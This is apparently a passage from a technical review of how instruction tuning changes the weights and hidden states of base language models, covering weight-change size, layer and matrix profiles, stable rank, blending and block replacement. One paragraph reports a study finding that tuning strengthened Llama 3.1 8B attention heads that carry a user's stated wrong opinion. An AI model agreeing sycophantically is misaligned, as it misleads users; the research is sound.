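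When Altaf repeated the random-number test with a change of 12.7% on the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, the model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 64.5% to 11.9%. Dropping half the entries of its weight difference would probably break the model too. Tolerance to dropping therefore depends on the size of the weight change, but also on how well the model tolerates noise, which may vary with model size. A large model that tolerates more dropping could have a smaller weight change, a greater resistance to noise, or both.

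A strong base model can keep benchmark scores high even when compression removes the effects of tuning. Llama 2 70B solves 52.7% of GSM8K problems before tuning and 47.6% after it, so a compression method that erased the weight difference between the two versions would raise the score. Liu and colleagues similarly note that it is hard to tell whether their averaged benchmark results are due to the compression method or the base model. The problem may be worse for larger models, whose base versions already do well on many tests.

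At both 8B and 70B, Cao and colleagues subtracted the Llama 3 base model's weights from the Llama 3 chat model's and added the difference to the newer Llama 3.1 base model, with no further training. On a test of following precise instructions, this raised the 8B model's score from 32.3 to 72.3 and the 70B model's from 66.2 to 83.9. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, the new models did about as well as the original Llama 3 chat models at both sizes.

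They also multiplied the difference by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 before adding it. Performance changed gradually and mostly peaked near a factor of 1. The 70B difference is thus as easy to transfer as the 8B one, but this doesn't show how large either difference is. A large difference could transfer just as well as a small one, and the scaling test varies each difference only relative to its own size.

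### The gap above 8B

Two papers come close to supplying the missing values. *Weight Patching* (2026) plots the changes in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B and discusses how they divide between attention and MLP weights, but its discussion gives no overall figure for either model. Cao and colleagues plot the norms of weight differences for several Llama models. These norms grow with the number of weights, so comparing sizes would require dividing them by the norms of the base models' weights.

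The gap matters because the existing series give very different predictions for the change from 8B to 70B. If the relative weight change fell by 10% with each doubling of model size, as in OLMo 2, it would be a little over a quarter lower at 70B. If it followed the Llama 3 trend, it would be about three-quarters lower, and if it kept rising as it does from Qwen2.5-3B to 7B, it would more than double. None of these series is reliable enough to favour one prediction.

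This gap should not be hard to fill. Comparing weights takes far less hardware than running a model, because a program can load one pair of matrices at a time and calculate their norms. For Llama 2 70B, the main requirement is disk space for two models of 138 GB each.

Liu and colleagues have already calculated most of what is needed for Llama 2. Before calibration, each of their α values is the average absolute change in one matrix. If the changes follow a bell curve, their root-mean-square size is about 1.25 times that average, which gives:

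relative weight change ≈ 1.25 × α / (root-mean-square size of the base weights)

The main text of *BitDelta* reports test scores and file sizes but not the α values. With the uncalibrated α values for the 7B, 13B and 70B models, anyone could estimate how much the weights change at all three sizes in the same way.

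## Which layers and matrices change most

No depth pattern appears in every family. In most released pairs, relative weight change is spread fairly evenly over the blocks, but it is highest in the first and last blocks of Llama 3.2 1B and apparently before the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The absolute size of the change often grows toward the output. MLP matrices change more than attention matrices in three Llama chat models between 3B and 13B, but the order is different for some other kinds of tuning.

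### Comparing models of different depth

Relative depth, which is a block's index divided by the number of blocks, works well for comparing patterns that stretch with the network, such as a broad peak in the middle. It works less well at the ends of the network. The final block is one of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B but one of 80 in Llama 2 70B. If tuning always changed the final block most, the peak would be five times narrower on this scale in the 70B model than in the 1B model, and a plot that averages blocks into ten groups could hide it.

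### What a block average hides

Wang's value for a block is an average over all its tensors, so one heavily changed matrix could go unnoticed. To check this, Wang also found the most-changed tensor in each block of three models:

| Model | Average tensor | Most-changed tensor per block, averaged over blocks | Most-changed tensor in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
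| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.2% | 18.2% | 19.2% |

These appendix values disagree with the main table, so they are only useful for comparisons within a row. Wang says the most-changed tensor consistently changes 1.5 times as much as the average, but in Qwen2.5-3B it changes twice as much.

The small vectors in each block could explain most of the gap. If only the seven matrices changed, their average change would be 12/7 of the block average in Qwen2.5 and 9/7 in Mistral and Llama. The most-changed tensor would then be only about a sixth above the matrix average in all three models, although the Qwen2.5 values are too heavily rounded to be sure. Qwen2.5 also has more vectors per block, which would explain why its ratio is the largest.

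Some evidence suggests that normalization vectors do change less. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compares three tuned versions of Qwen3-14B with what it describes as the base model. About 98% of the weights in the blocks differ, but only 55% of the normalization weights do. The normalization figure is exactly 55.23% for all three versions, even though two went through SFT and one through reinforcement learning. Separate changes in each run would be unlikely to produce identical figures. The comparison probably used Alibaba's chat model as the starting point, as Qi and colleagues seem to have done, in which case the 55% mostly reflects Alibaba's own instruction tuning. Nearly half of the normalization weights kept the same bf16 value, so they would have moved by less than about 0.4%.

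### Depth profiles of released models

The main table in Wang's study gives the range of relative weight change over the blocks of each model:

| Model | Blocks | Least-changed to most-changed block |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 4% to 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 1% to 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 1% to 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 0.4% to 1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 12% to 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 10% to 12% |
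| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4% to 5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 4% to 8% |

Wang calls the Mistral and Qwen2.5 profiles uniform. They are nearly flat in percentage points, partly because all their values are small. The most-changed block of Mistral 7B, however, changed about two and a half times as much as the least-changed one, a larger ratio than in any of the Llama models.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the first and last blocks changed most, but only slightly more than the rest. The average over all 16 blocks is 15.6%, so if those two changed by 17%, the other 14 changed by 15.4% on average. These are also the two blocks where blending the base and chat weights increases the model's prediction error. The changes in the 3B and 8B models fall within narrow ranges, so similar peaks are unlikely there. The 1B model is the smallest of the three, but Meta also made it by pruning, so it is unclear whether its peaks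 are related to its size.

Gemma 2 2B changed most unevenly across its blocks. Blocks 5 to 14, at relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.5, changed by 5.7% to 6.4%. From block 16 onward, the change falls to 2.2%. (These values don't match the 4% to 8% in the main table.) The change in direction, which Wang measures as 1 minus the cosine, instead rises almost steadily with depth, averaging 0.0007 over the first 12 blocks and 0.0011 over the last 14.

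The two measures can legitimately disagree because scaling a matrix increases the relative change without lowering the cosine. Scaling could explain a peak in relative change in the middle blocks, but not the low values in the final blocks, because a given cosine requires a relative change of at least √(1 − cos²).

The key matrix in block 24 has the lowest cosine in the model, 0.99741, so it must have changed by at least 7.2%. The last 14 blocks have an average cosine of 0.99887, so their average change must be at least 3.1%. It would be that small only if some tensors had the minimum cosine of 0.99741 and the rest had not changed. The final blocks have the lowest cosines of the 14, so their change should be above 3.1%, not close to 2.2%.

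At least one of the Gemma profiles must therefore be wrong or use a formula other than the one stated. Dividing by the sum of both norms, as Wang's control experiment appears to do, would roughly halve the ratios. Correcting for this by doubling the reported ratios would put the late blocks at 4.4%, which fits their cosines, but would raise the middle blocks to about 12%. The cosines of the first 12 blocks allow an average change in direction of less than 4%, so most of that 12% would have to be scaling.

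Such strong scaling in only one part of the network seems unlikely. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) compared the singular values of matrices before and after tuning. In its main example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, instruction tuning multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor in every block. The paper found no such regularity between that base model and the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B. Gemma might behave differently, but its peak before the middle of the network is weak evidence that tuning concentrates there.

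### Larger changes toward the output

Unlike released models, the models in a controlled experiment all get the same training. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) trained base models of 7B to 9B parameters on ten datasets, with 1,000 examples from each. Its main results cover ten models, including OLMo, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and several models for Chinese and Japanese. On average, the raw size of the weight change grew toward the upper layers.

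Harada and colleagues correlated the change at each depth with the gain in benchmark accuracy. The correlation peaked at a relative depth of about 0.6, where the changes were also the most similar from one model to another. The largest changes were at other depths. The correlation does not show that the middle blocks caused the gains, but it is a reason not to assume that the most-changed block is the most important.

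Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report a similar rise for Mistral 7B and the OLMo 2 family from 1B to 32B. They measured weight change only in the attention matrices, and they used their own fine-tuned models, not the released chat models. In OLMo 2 13B, the norm of the change was about 0.05 in the early blocks, rose after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the final block.

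The twofold rise in OLMo 2 13B is in absolute change. If its weights are also larger in later blocks, as Wang notes for Gemma 2 2B, the relative change could rise less steeply or not at all. Larger weights in later blocks may also explain why Harada and colleagues found a rise in models from families that look nearly flat in Wang's table. Dividing each block's change by the norm of its base weights would show whether the two results conflict.

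The fine-tuning by Zhao and colleagues also changed the weights very little. The attention matrices in one block of OLMo 2 13B hold about 105 million weights, so a change with a total norm of 0.10 means a typical change of 0.00001 per weight. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the relative change is 0.05%. This is over a hundred times smaller than the 7.3% change in the released SFT model at 7B, so it may be distributed differently across layers and matrices.

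At 120B, the only evidence comes from LoRA training. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) finds more than half of the squared change in the last third of the model, where an even spread would put about a third. The paper also reports that after the developers stored the updated weights in bf16, the cosine between the remaining change and the trained update was only 0.26, so about 7% of the remaining squared change (0.26²) lies in the trained direction. The distribution across layers therefore depends heavily on where updates survived rounding, and it is weak evidence of how a full chat model differs from its base.

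### Attention and MLP matrices

Among released pairs, the clearest comparison across sizes is between matrix types. *Weight Patching* compares Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B with their chat models and finds that the MLP matrices change more on average than the attention matrices at all three sizes. In the 3B model, the gate matrices stand out most. The three models come from different Llama generations, so the result holds across some variation in training recipe, but they all come from one developer.

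The paper labels these changes as relative but gives no percentages, and it does not report whether the peak moves to a different relative depth in larger models. Llama 2 13B appears to be the largest released pair with a published layer-by-layer profile.

Whether attention or MLP matrices change more can depend on how researchers normalize the change. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compares a released medical model with the general model its developers started from. The attention matrices show the clearest peaks in relative change, while the MLP matrices account for a large share of the total squared change. Both can be true because the MLP matrices are larger. Suppose an attention matrix with a norm of 10 changes by 1, and an MLP matrix with a norm of 40 changes by 2. The attention matrix has the larger relative change, 10% against 5%, but the MLP matrix contributes four-fifths of their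 total squared change.

If the changes in the Llama models are relative to the base weights, as labelled, normalization alone would not explain why the MLP changes most in them. The medical model had specialized training instead of ordinary instruction tuning, so the type of training may matter.

The matrix that changes most can also vary with depth within one model. *LsrIF* (2026), a study of training on instructions with a logical structure, reports that the largest relative changes in the lower layers were in the value, output, up and down matrices. In the upper layers, the key matrices changed more noticeably and the value matrices were more stable. In Gemma 2 2B, the lowest cosine in the first 12 blocks belongs to a down matrix and the lowest in the last 14 belongs to a key matrix, which fits this pattern. Two matrices are far too few to establish a rule, but a block average would hide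 such a shift.

Reasoning training may affect a model's matrices differently from ordinary instruction tuning. He and Cao found that in models trained on long reasoning answers from a stronger model, the singular values of the attention output matrix grew by a larger factor than those of other matrices. Ordinary instruction-tuned models did not show this difference. Both kinds of model in their main example have 1.5 billion parameters and the same architecture, so at least this difference comes from the training recipe.

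Most of these comparisons leave out the embeddings and the output head, which can change considerably. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025), they changed most, followed by gate matrices in layers 21 to 23. That study uses absolute norms, which tend to be higher for very large matrices, and an embedding matrix has a row for every token in the vocabulary. Learning a new language is also more likely to change a model's embeddings than learning to answer questions in a language it already knows.

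### Do blocks with larger gradients change more?

Training changes weights by following gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction error responds to each weight, so one might expect the blocks with the largest gradients to change most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the changes grow toward the output for a similar reason: the training signal is strongest in the final layers and weakens as it passes back through the network.

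Wang tested the general idea on the base version of Gemma 2 2B by calculating gradients on 12 short English texts, including factual writing, stories, code and questions with answers. For each block, Wang divided the gradient norm by the weight norm, then compared the result with how far the block's cosine fell below 1 after instruction tuning.

The correlation over the 26 blocks was −0.12, or −0.10 when calculated from ranks. Gradients were largest in blocks 12 to 17 and smaller in blocks 22 to 25, where the cosines fell furthest. This is hard to reconcile with a signal that is strongest at the output, at least for this model and these texts. With only 26 blocks, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.3, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely but a weak one is possible.

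It also covers only gradients on generic text, and Gemma's SFT and RLHF could produce large gradients in different blocks. The size of a weight's gradient at the start of training is a limited guide to how much the weight will change. Small gradients that point the same way at every step can move a weight further than large ones that keep reversing. Common optimizers such as Adam also divide each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which removes much of the advantage of a large gradient.

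The choice of cosine as the measure of change also matters here. In the disputed profile of relative change, Gemma's middle blocks changed most and its final blocks least. That is closer to the gradient profile, so using relative change instead could give a positive correlation.

Wang notes that a better test would need the actual tuning data or intermediate checkpoints, neither of which Google has published for this model. For OLMo 2 1B, both the training data and the checkpoints after each tuning stage are public. Researchers could calculate gradients on the real SFT examples, starting from the correct parent checkpoint, and compare them with the change in each block.

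## What a weight change of a given size does to the model

Relative weight change measures how far the weights moved, but not in which direction, so a change of a given size can turn a base model into a working assistant or ruin it.

### Equal distances, different effects

Altaf tested Qwen3-0.6B with a random weight change as large as the one from instruction tuning. The random change cut GSM8K accuracy from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, while the instruction-tuned chat model scored 64.5%.

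Part of the loss came from overlong answers. Between 29% and 59% of the altered models' answers hit the token limit, compared with 5% for the base model. But even among the answers that finished, only 7% to 8% were right, compared with 63% for the base model.

The order is different on plain text. Altaf also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on Wikipedia articles. It was 18.1 for the base model, 33.1 for the randomly altered models and 50.1 for the chat model, so by this test alone, tuning did more damage than random changes.

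The test covers one model, and others may tolerate noise better. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train models to withstand random weight changes, so size alone does not determine this tolerance.

A small weight change in a useful direction can also affect a model's scores more than a larger one. Qi and colleagues tested several models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning changed one model's weights by 0.1% and raised its average score from 35.8% to 50.1%. SFT changed another's weights by 2.4%, and its average score fell slightly to 35.0%.

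Two of Altaf's own training runs moved the weights by the same distance but had different results. Both runs applied DPO to Qwen2.5-0.5B after SFT. One used real preference labels, and the other swapped the labels in a random half of the pairs, which left nothing to learn. On new pairs, the model trained with real labels preferred the better answer 65% of the time, while the other did so 51% of the time, about chance.

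Across eight pairs of base and chat models, however, Wang found a correlation of 0.82 between relative weight change and the gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With only eight pairs, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The three pairs that changed least gained nothing or lost slightly, while Gemma 2 2B and the two Llama 3.2 models gained 5 to 9 points. The three models that gained most have 3 billion parameters or fewer and come from only two families, so the correlation may reflect their tuning recipes rather than the size of the weight change.

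### Singular values and stable rank

Singular value decomposition can help show how many directions a weight change uses. It splits a matrix into pairs of directions, one for the input and one for the output. Each pair has a singular value, which is how strongly the matrix carries the input direction to the output direction. The squares of the singular values add up to the square of the Frobenius norm.

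Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Suppose a change has the singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 25, so its norm is 5 and its stable rank is 25/16, or about 1.6. A change with four singular values of 2.5 also has a norm of 5, but its stable rank is 4. Altaf divides the stable rank by its largest possible value, which is 4 here, so the two changes would score 0.39 and 1.

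Even random matrices do not score 1, because their singular values differ too. A large square random matrix scores about 0.25, and rectangular ones score higher. Altaf therefore compared each released change with random matrices of the same shapes:

| Change | Stable rank | Random matrices | How many times lower than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.086 | 0.354 | 4.1 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.039 | 0.356 | 9.1 |
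| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.075 | 0.336 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.280 | 0.434 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.051 | 0.432 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.124 | 0.342 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.082 | 0.373 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT only | 0.080 | 0.336 | 4.2 |

Every weight change is more concentrated than noise, but concentration doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. In both Qwen families, the change is more concentrated in the larger model, but each family has only two sizes. In SmolLM2, the only family with three sizes, the change is most concentrated in the middle one.

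Concentration is not specific to instruction tuning either. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on instruction examples, Wikipedia articles and Python code, with the same optimizer settings and number of tokens. The stable ranks were 0.097 for instructions, 0.093 for Wikipedia and 0.094 for code. On SmolLM2 360M, the stable ranks differed more, but instruction data (0.025) still fell between Wikipedia (0.020) and code (0.034).

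A large weight change doesn't show that the model learned a lot. Training on Wikipedia text with its words shuffled moved the weights furthest, although a model can learn little from it beyond word frequencies. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the change had a norm of 12.3, compared with 10.4 for instruction data. Shuffled text also gave the most concentrated change in both models, and Altaf has no explanation for this.

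The training data had more influence on which directions the change used. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of each pair of changes, using a score that is 1 for complete overlap and would be 0.02 for random directions. In SmolLM2 360M, two runs on the same kind of data scored 0.34 to 0.51, while runs on different kinds of data (instructions, Wikipedia and code) scored 0.12 to 0.13.

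In the random-number test, the directions of the weight change mattered more than its singular values. When Altaf gave the random change the same singular values as the real one, and therefore the same stable rank, the Qwen3-0.6B base model still solved only 5.8% of the GSM8K problems.

Altaf also tested an argument by Wu and colleagues, who had measured how many directions the full weight matrices effectively use. They found almost the same number before and after tuning and took this as a sign that tuning is superficial. In Qwen3-0.6B, real tuning changed that number by 0.13%. The random change that wrecked the model shifted it by only 0.5%, so the number can stay nearly constant even when the model is severely damaged.

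### Rescaling and rotation

He and Cao looked for a regular pattern in how tuning changes these directions. If the base matrix is U Σ Vᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the input and output directions, they approximate the tuned matrix as:

W_chat ≈ (U Q) (α Σ) (V Q)ᵀ

The number α rescales all the singular values by the same factor, and Q rotates the input and output directions in the same way.

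α is about 0.90 for the Qwen2.5-Math chat models at both 1.5B and 7B, compared with about 0.996 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.999 for Qwen2.5-14B. Since the two math models are much closer to each other than to the others, α seems to depend more on the training recipe than on size. An α of 0.90 means a relative weight change of at least 10%, even though uniform shrinking doesn't change any directions in the weights.

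He and Cao tested the rescaling part by replacing tuned models' singular values with those of their base models, multiplied by a rounded α. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's chat model went from 85.1% to 85.6%, and Qwen2.5-14B's went from 94.2% to 94.1%. When they used the singular values of the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B in the math model, its score fell to zero. The detailed changes that tuning makes to individual singular values therefore seem to matter little, at least for this test.

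In a test of the rotations, the output directions in the 1.5B math model's attention matrices were replaced with the base model's, while the rotated input directions were kept. The model produced nonsense and scored zero on all four benchmarks. Rotating the output directions to match the input directions again brought the GSM8K score back to 84.5%.

A small weight change can rotate a matrix's singular vectors by a large angle if its singular values are almost equal. For example, changing both zeros to 0.02 in a matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) is a relative weight change of only 2%, but it rotates the input and output singular vectors by 38 degrees. Undoing the rotation on one side alone would change the matrix by 65%. He and Cao's intervention may likewise have been far larger than the tuning it was meant to undo, which would make their result less surprising.

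The example also suggests that the rotations match because the change is small. If the matrix as a whole hardly changes, its input and output directions have to rotate together. A random change of the same size might produce much the same pattern, so the rotations need to be compared with noise, as Altaf did for stable rank.

### Changes outside the base model's directions

Qi and colleagues instead split the weight change itself into three parts, using the base matrix's directions as a fixed frame:

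- Rescaling strengthens or weakens the base model's existing pairs of directions.
- Rotation connects an existing input direction to a different existing output direction.
- The out-of-frame part uses directions that the base matrix ignored or could not write to.

A square matrix with no zero singular values uses every direction, so it has no out-of-frame part. A matrix that turns four inputs into two outputs responds to at most two independent input directions, and tuning can make it respond to different ones.

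He and Cao's formula has no out-of-frame part, but Qi and colleagues found that about 26% to 56% of the squared change is out of frame. The two results are compatible because the formula approximates the whole tuned matrix. The change is only a few percent of the weights, so the formula can be accurate to within a few percent of the weights and still miss much of the change.

The split between rotation and the out-of-frame part mostly reflects the shapes of the matrices, as Qi and colleagues note. In OLMo 2 7B, the four attention matrices are square and the three MLP matrices measure 4,096 by 11,008. If the weight change were random, all of its attention part and 37% of its MLP part would lie inside the frame, an average of 73% across the seven matrices, compared with 74% for the real SFT change.

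Qi and colleagues then removed the rescaling part from tuned models and tested them again. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had raised the score by at least one point, the model's score stayed within 4.3 points of the full version's. The exception was a 1.5B model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The 1.5B model's score fell from 49.2% to 28.9%, and it often got stuck reconsidering its answer over and over.

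These 24 cases are weaker evidence than they sound. In most of them, rescaling made up no more than 1.1% of the squared change, so the test removed very little. Only two stages had a substantial rescaling part, and Qi and colleagues compared both with removing a random part of the same size:

| Model | Full change | Without rescaling | Without a random part of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 49.2% | 28.9% | 44.2% |
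| 8B reasoning model trained from Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Rescaling mattered more than a random part in one model and less in the other.

Adding only part of a useful change can also be worse than adding none, as it was for the 8B model. The base model scored 21.2%. Adding only the rotation part lowered the score to 9.5%, and adding only the out-of-frame part lowered it to 9.7%. Adding both raised it to 56.1%.

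The evaluation is mostly mathematics, so it is weak evidence about ordinary instruction tuning. SFT raised OLMo 2 7B's score on these tests from 5.0% to 8.6%, and removing the rescaling part of the weight change lowered it to 7.5%. The differences are too small, and the scores too low, to show which part of the change makes the model follow instructions.

### Blending base and chat weights

Another way to test a weight change is to apply it gradually. Wang blended the blocks of base and chat models in steps of 10% and measured the prediction error on Wikipedia text. If two models rely on incompatible arrangements of weights, the error usually rises between them. *BUMP* (2026) describes the standard measure of this rise, the loss barrier, which is the highest error on the path minus the average error of the two endpoints. The endpoints should have similar errors.

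Wang found no barrier between the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. Prediction error fell steadily from the tuned weights to the base weights, by 0.04 to 0.09 nats in total. One extra nat of error divides the probability the model gives the correct token by about 2.7, on average. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) also reports no sharp barriers between base models and their tuned versions.

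For Llama 3.2 1B, the error rose from 3.2 nats at the chat end to 5.9 at the base end. The model is the smallest of the five and had the largest relative weight change in Wang's study, which might suggest that small models move to an incompatible region of weights.

But Wang apparently blended only the blocks and kept the chat model's embeddings, final normalization and output head throughout. The "base" end is then a hybrid of base blocks and these chat components. Its error of 5.9 nats means a perplexity of about 370, which is implausibly bad for the real base model. The error was also highest at that end, not in the middle, so the 2.7 nats probably come from a mismatch inside the hybrid. Blending the last block alone raised the error by 2.8 nats, as much as blending all 16.

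Blending the embeddings and output head as well would show whether there is a barrier between the two real models. Tuning can change these parts considerably. Altaf found a 13% change in the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B. When Altaf added only the real change in the attention and MLP matrices to the base model, it solved just 19.9% of the GSM8K problems with the base model's prompt. Some of the low score was due to long chat-style answers that ran out of tokens, but the base model's unchanged embeddings may also have contributed.

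Along the four flat paths, low error on Wikipedia text shows that the blended model still predicts plain text, but not that it still follows instructions. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of ability on models between base and chat. Across several families and sizes, weakening the tuning improved results on tasks given through a few examples in the prompt but made instruction following somewhat worse.

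Altaf shrank the whole weight change in Qwen3-0.6B, with mixed results. At about three-quarters of the change's full size, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.3% to 65.8%, with several answers sampled per problem. At about two-thirds, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 25.9% to 22.9%, although that drop could be chance.

### Code and math models as a yardstick

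Altaf measured a relative weight change of 92% between Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and its code model and 156% for its math model, compared with 1.2% for its chat model. Some of the 156% comes from the weights growing larger, since He and Cao's scaling factors imply that the math model's singular values are roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as large as the general model's.

Blending failed badly for both models, raising the error by 6.7 nats for the code model and 7.8 for the math model. These figures have the same hybrid problem as the Llama 3.2 1B figure. Blending only the first block of the code model raised the error by up to 9.1 nats, more than blending all 28 blocks did, which suggests that much of the increase came from a mismatch between parts of the model.

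Still, the damage was much more widespread than in Llama 3.2 1B. Blending a single block raised the error by more than 0.1 nats for 27 of the 28 blocks in the code model and 10 of the 28 in the math model, but only for the first and last blocks in Llama 3.2 1B. The chat models are therefore much closer to their base models than the code and math models are, both in distance and in how well their blocks fit together.

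The largest weight change in any chat model discussed here is 15.6%, and the reasoning models that Qi and colleagues studied reach 29%. Wang tested no blends in the wide range between 15.6% and the changes in the code and math models, so these results do not show how large a change must be before blending starts to fail.

### Replacing chat blocks with base blocks

Wang also replaced blocks of each chat model with the corresponding base blocks and ran four multiple-choice tests. MMLU and ARC-Challenge cover school and professional knowledge, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense. Each cell gives the score before and after the replacement:

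| Chat model | Blocks replaced | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 of 24 | 45.8 → 46.7 | 33.9 → 32.3 | 52.4 → 50.3 | 56.1 → 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 of 36 | 65.5 → 65.0 | 48.1 → 46.8 | 75.1 → 73.5 | 69.4 → 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 of 28 | 72.9 → 74.1 | 51.0 → 51.3 | 67.7 → 68.3 | 76.0 → 78.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 of 32 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 59.3 → 51.7 | 73.0 → 70.3 | 76.3 → 77.0 |
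| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 of 32 | 67.7 → 65.0 | 51.7 → 50.0 | 69.0 → 69.3 | 74.3 → 73.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 of 16 | 48.3 → 39.9 | 37.8 → 36.1 | 61.7 → 61.4 | 61.5 → 60.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 of 28 | 62.3 → 61.0 | 46.1 → 46.9 | 71.6 → 71.6 | 68.9 → 67.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 of 26 | 56.9 → 51.7 | 50.9 → 50.9 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 69.5 → 69.5 |

In the first five rows, the model after replacement keeps only the chat model's embeddings, final normalization and output head, so it is nearly the base model. Its high scores mean that the base model already did about as well on these tests, not that the effects of tuning survived.

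In Qwen2.5, the change in test scores varies little with model size. The average score over the four tests fell by 0.6 points at 0.5B and 1.2 points at 3B, and rose by 1.0 point at 7B. The 0.5B model kept its scores about as well as the larger models, even though its weights had changed several times as much.

The last three rows are not comparable with the rest because Wang replaced only some blocks. Llama 3.2 1B lost 8.4 points on MMLU, about as much as tuning had added, with only 6 of its 16 blocks replaced. Llama 3.2 3B lost little, but Wang replaced only 5 of its 28 blocks.

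Replacing all of Mistral 7B's blocks had an effect that appeared in its free-form answers but not in the multiple-choice tests. On 12 prompts, the model still wrote coherent and factually correct text, but it tended to continue the prompt instead of following the instruction. Tuning had changed the model's blocks by only 0.6% on average, so a change that small can evidently make much of the difference between a text predictor and an assistant.

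### What weight change says about reuse

If tuning changes the weights only slightly, the chat model plausibly still uses what its base model learned. The neurons keep their order, blending the two models usually works, and most blocks remain interchangeable between them for multiple-choice tests. But we can't tell from the size of the change which mechanisms the chat model reuses, or whether tuning strengthened some and suppressed others.

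Blending models cannot settle this either. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares two training methods that reach similar accuracy through different weight changes, and finds no significant barrier between the resulting models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that successful blending depends on both the height of the barrier and how much the two models share internal mechanisms.

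Researchers can test reuse directly by comparing the same component in both models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this for the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts that state a wrong answer. Tuning left the heads that retrieve the correct answer essentially unchanged but strengthened early heads that carry the stated opinion. The ten strongest early heads in the chat model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Choosing heads by their strength in the chat model exaggerates the difference somewhat, but the trend across all early heads was also toward stronger effects.

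*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about instructions. It finds that a base model can already represent a task internally, but needs instruction tuning before that representation can select the right circuit, the parts of the network that carry out the task. In both studies, tuning changes how the model uses mechanisms it already has, and this change cannot be inferred from relative weight change at any model size.

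## How far the hidden states move

In most of the models researchers have compared layer by layer, instruction tuning changes the residual stream most near the output. Researchers have much less evidence about how this change varies with model size, because few studies directly compare base models with their chat models at more than one size.

### Comparing two residual streams

To compare hidden states, a researcher feeds both models the same tokens and records the residual stream vector after each block. Neither model generates text, so the vectors line up token by token and block by block. The cosine and relative distance between two matching vectors, h_base and h_chat, use the same formulas as the cosine and relative change of weights, with the vectors in place of the weight matrices.

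Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two models arrange a whole set of inputs. The researcher puts the base model's vectors in a matrix H, with one row per input, and subtracts the average of each column. The product K = HHᵀ is then a table of how strongly each input's vector overlaps with every other. CKA is the cosine between the base model's table and the chat model's:

CKA = ⟨K_base, K_chat⟩ / (‖K_base‖ × ‖K_chat‖)

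Suppose a base model turns four inputs into the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The three scores react very differently to changes in the chat model:

| Change | Average cosine | Average relative distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four vectors rotate by 90 degrees | 0 | 141% | 1 |
| All four double in length | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| The first two triple in length | 1 | 100% | 0.78 |
| All four rotate by 90 degrees, but every vector in both models has a third entry of 100 | 0.9999 | 1.4% | 1 |

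Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change their dot products with each other, so CKA stays at 1 while the cosine falls to 0. In the last row, the same rotation barely affects the cosine or the relative distance, because one large shared entry makes up nearly all of each vector's length.

Instruction tuning is unlikely to rotate the whole residual stream, because later blocks respond to particular directions and their weights hardly change. But two unrelated networks can have a high CKA with a cosine near 0, so a high CKA does not show that a chat model came from the base model it is paired with.

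### What distorts the scores

Prompts for chat models use a template with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B writes gibberish when its prompt uses this template. Comparing base and chat models on templated prompts would therefore partly measure the base model's failure to handle the template. Plain text avoids this problem but can miss changes that appear only in conversation.

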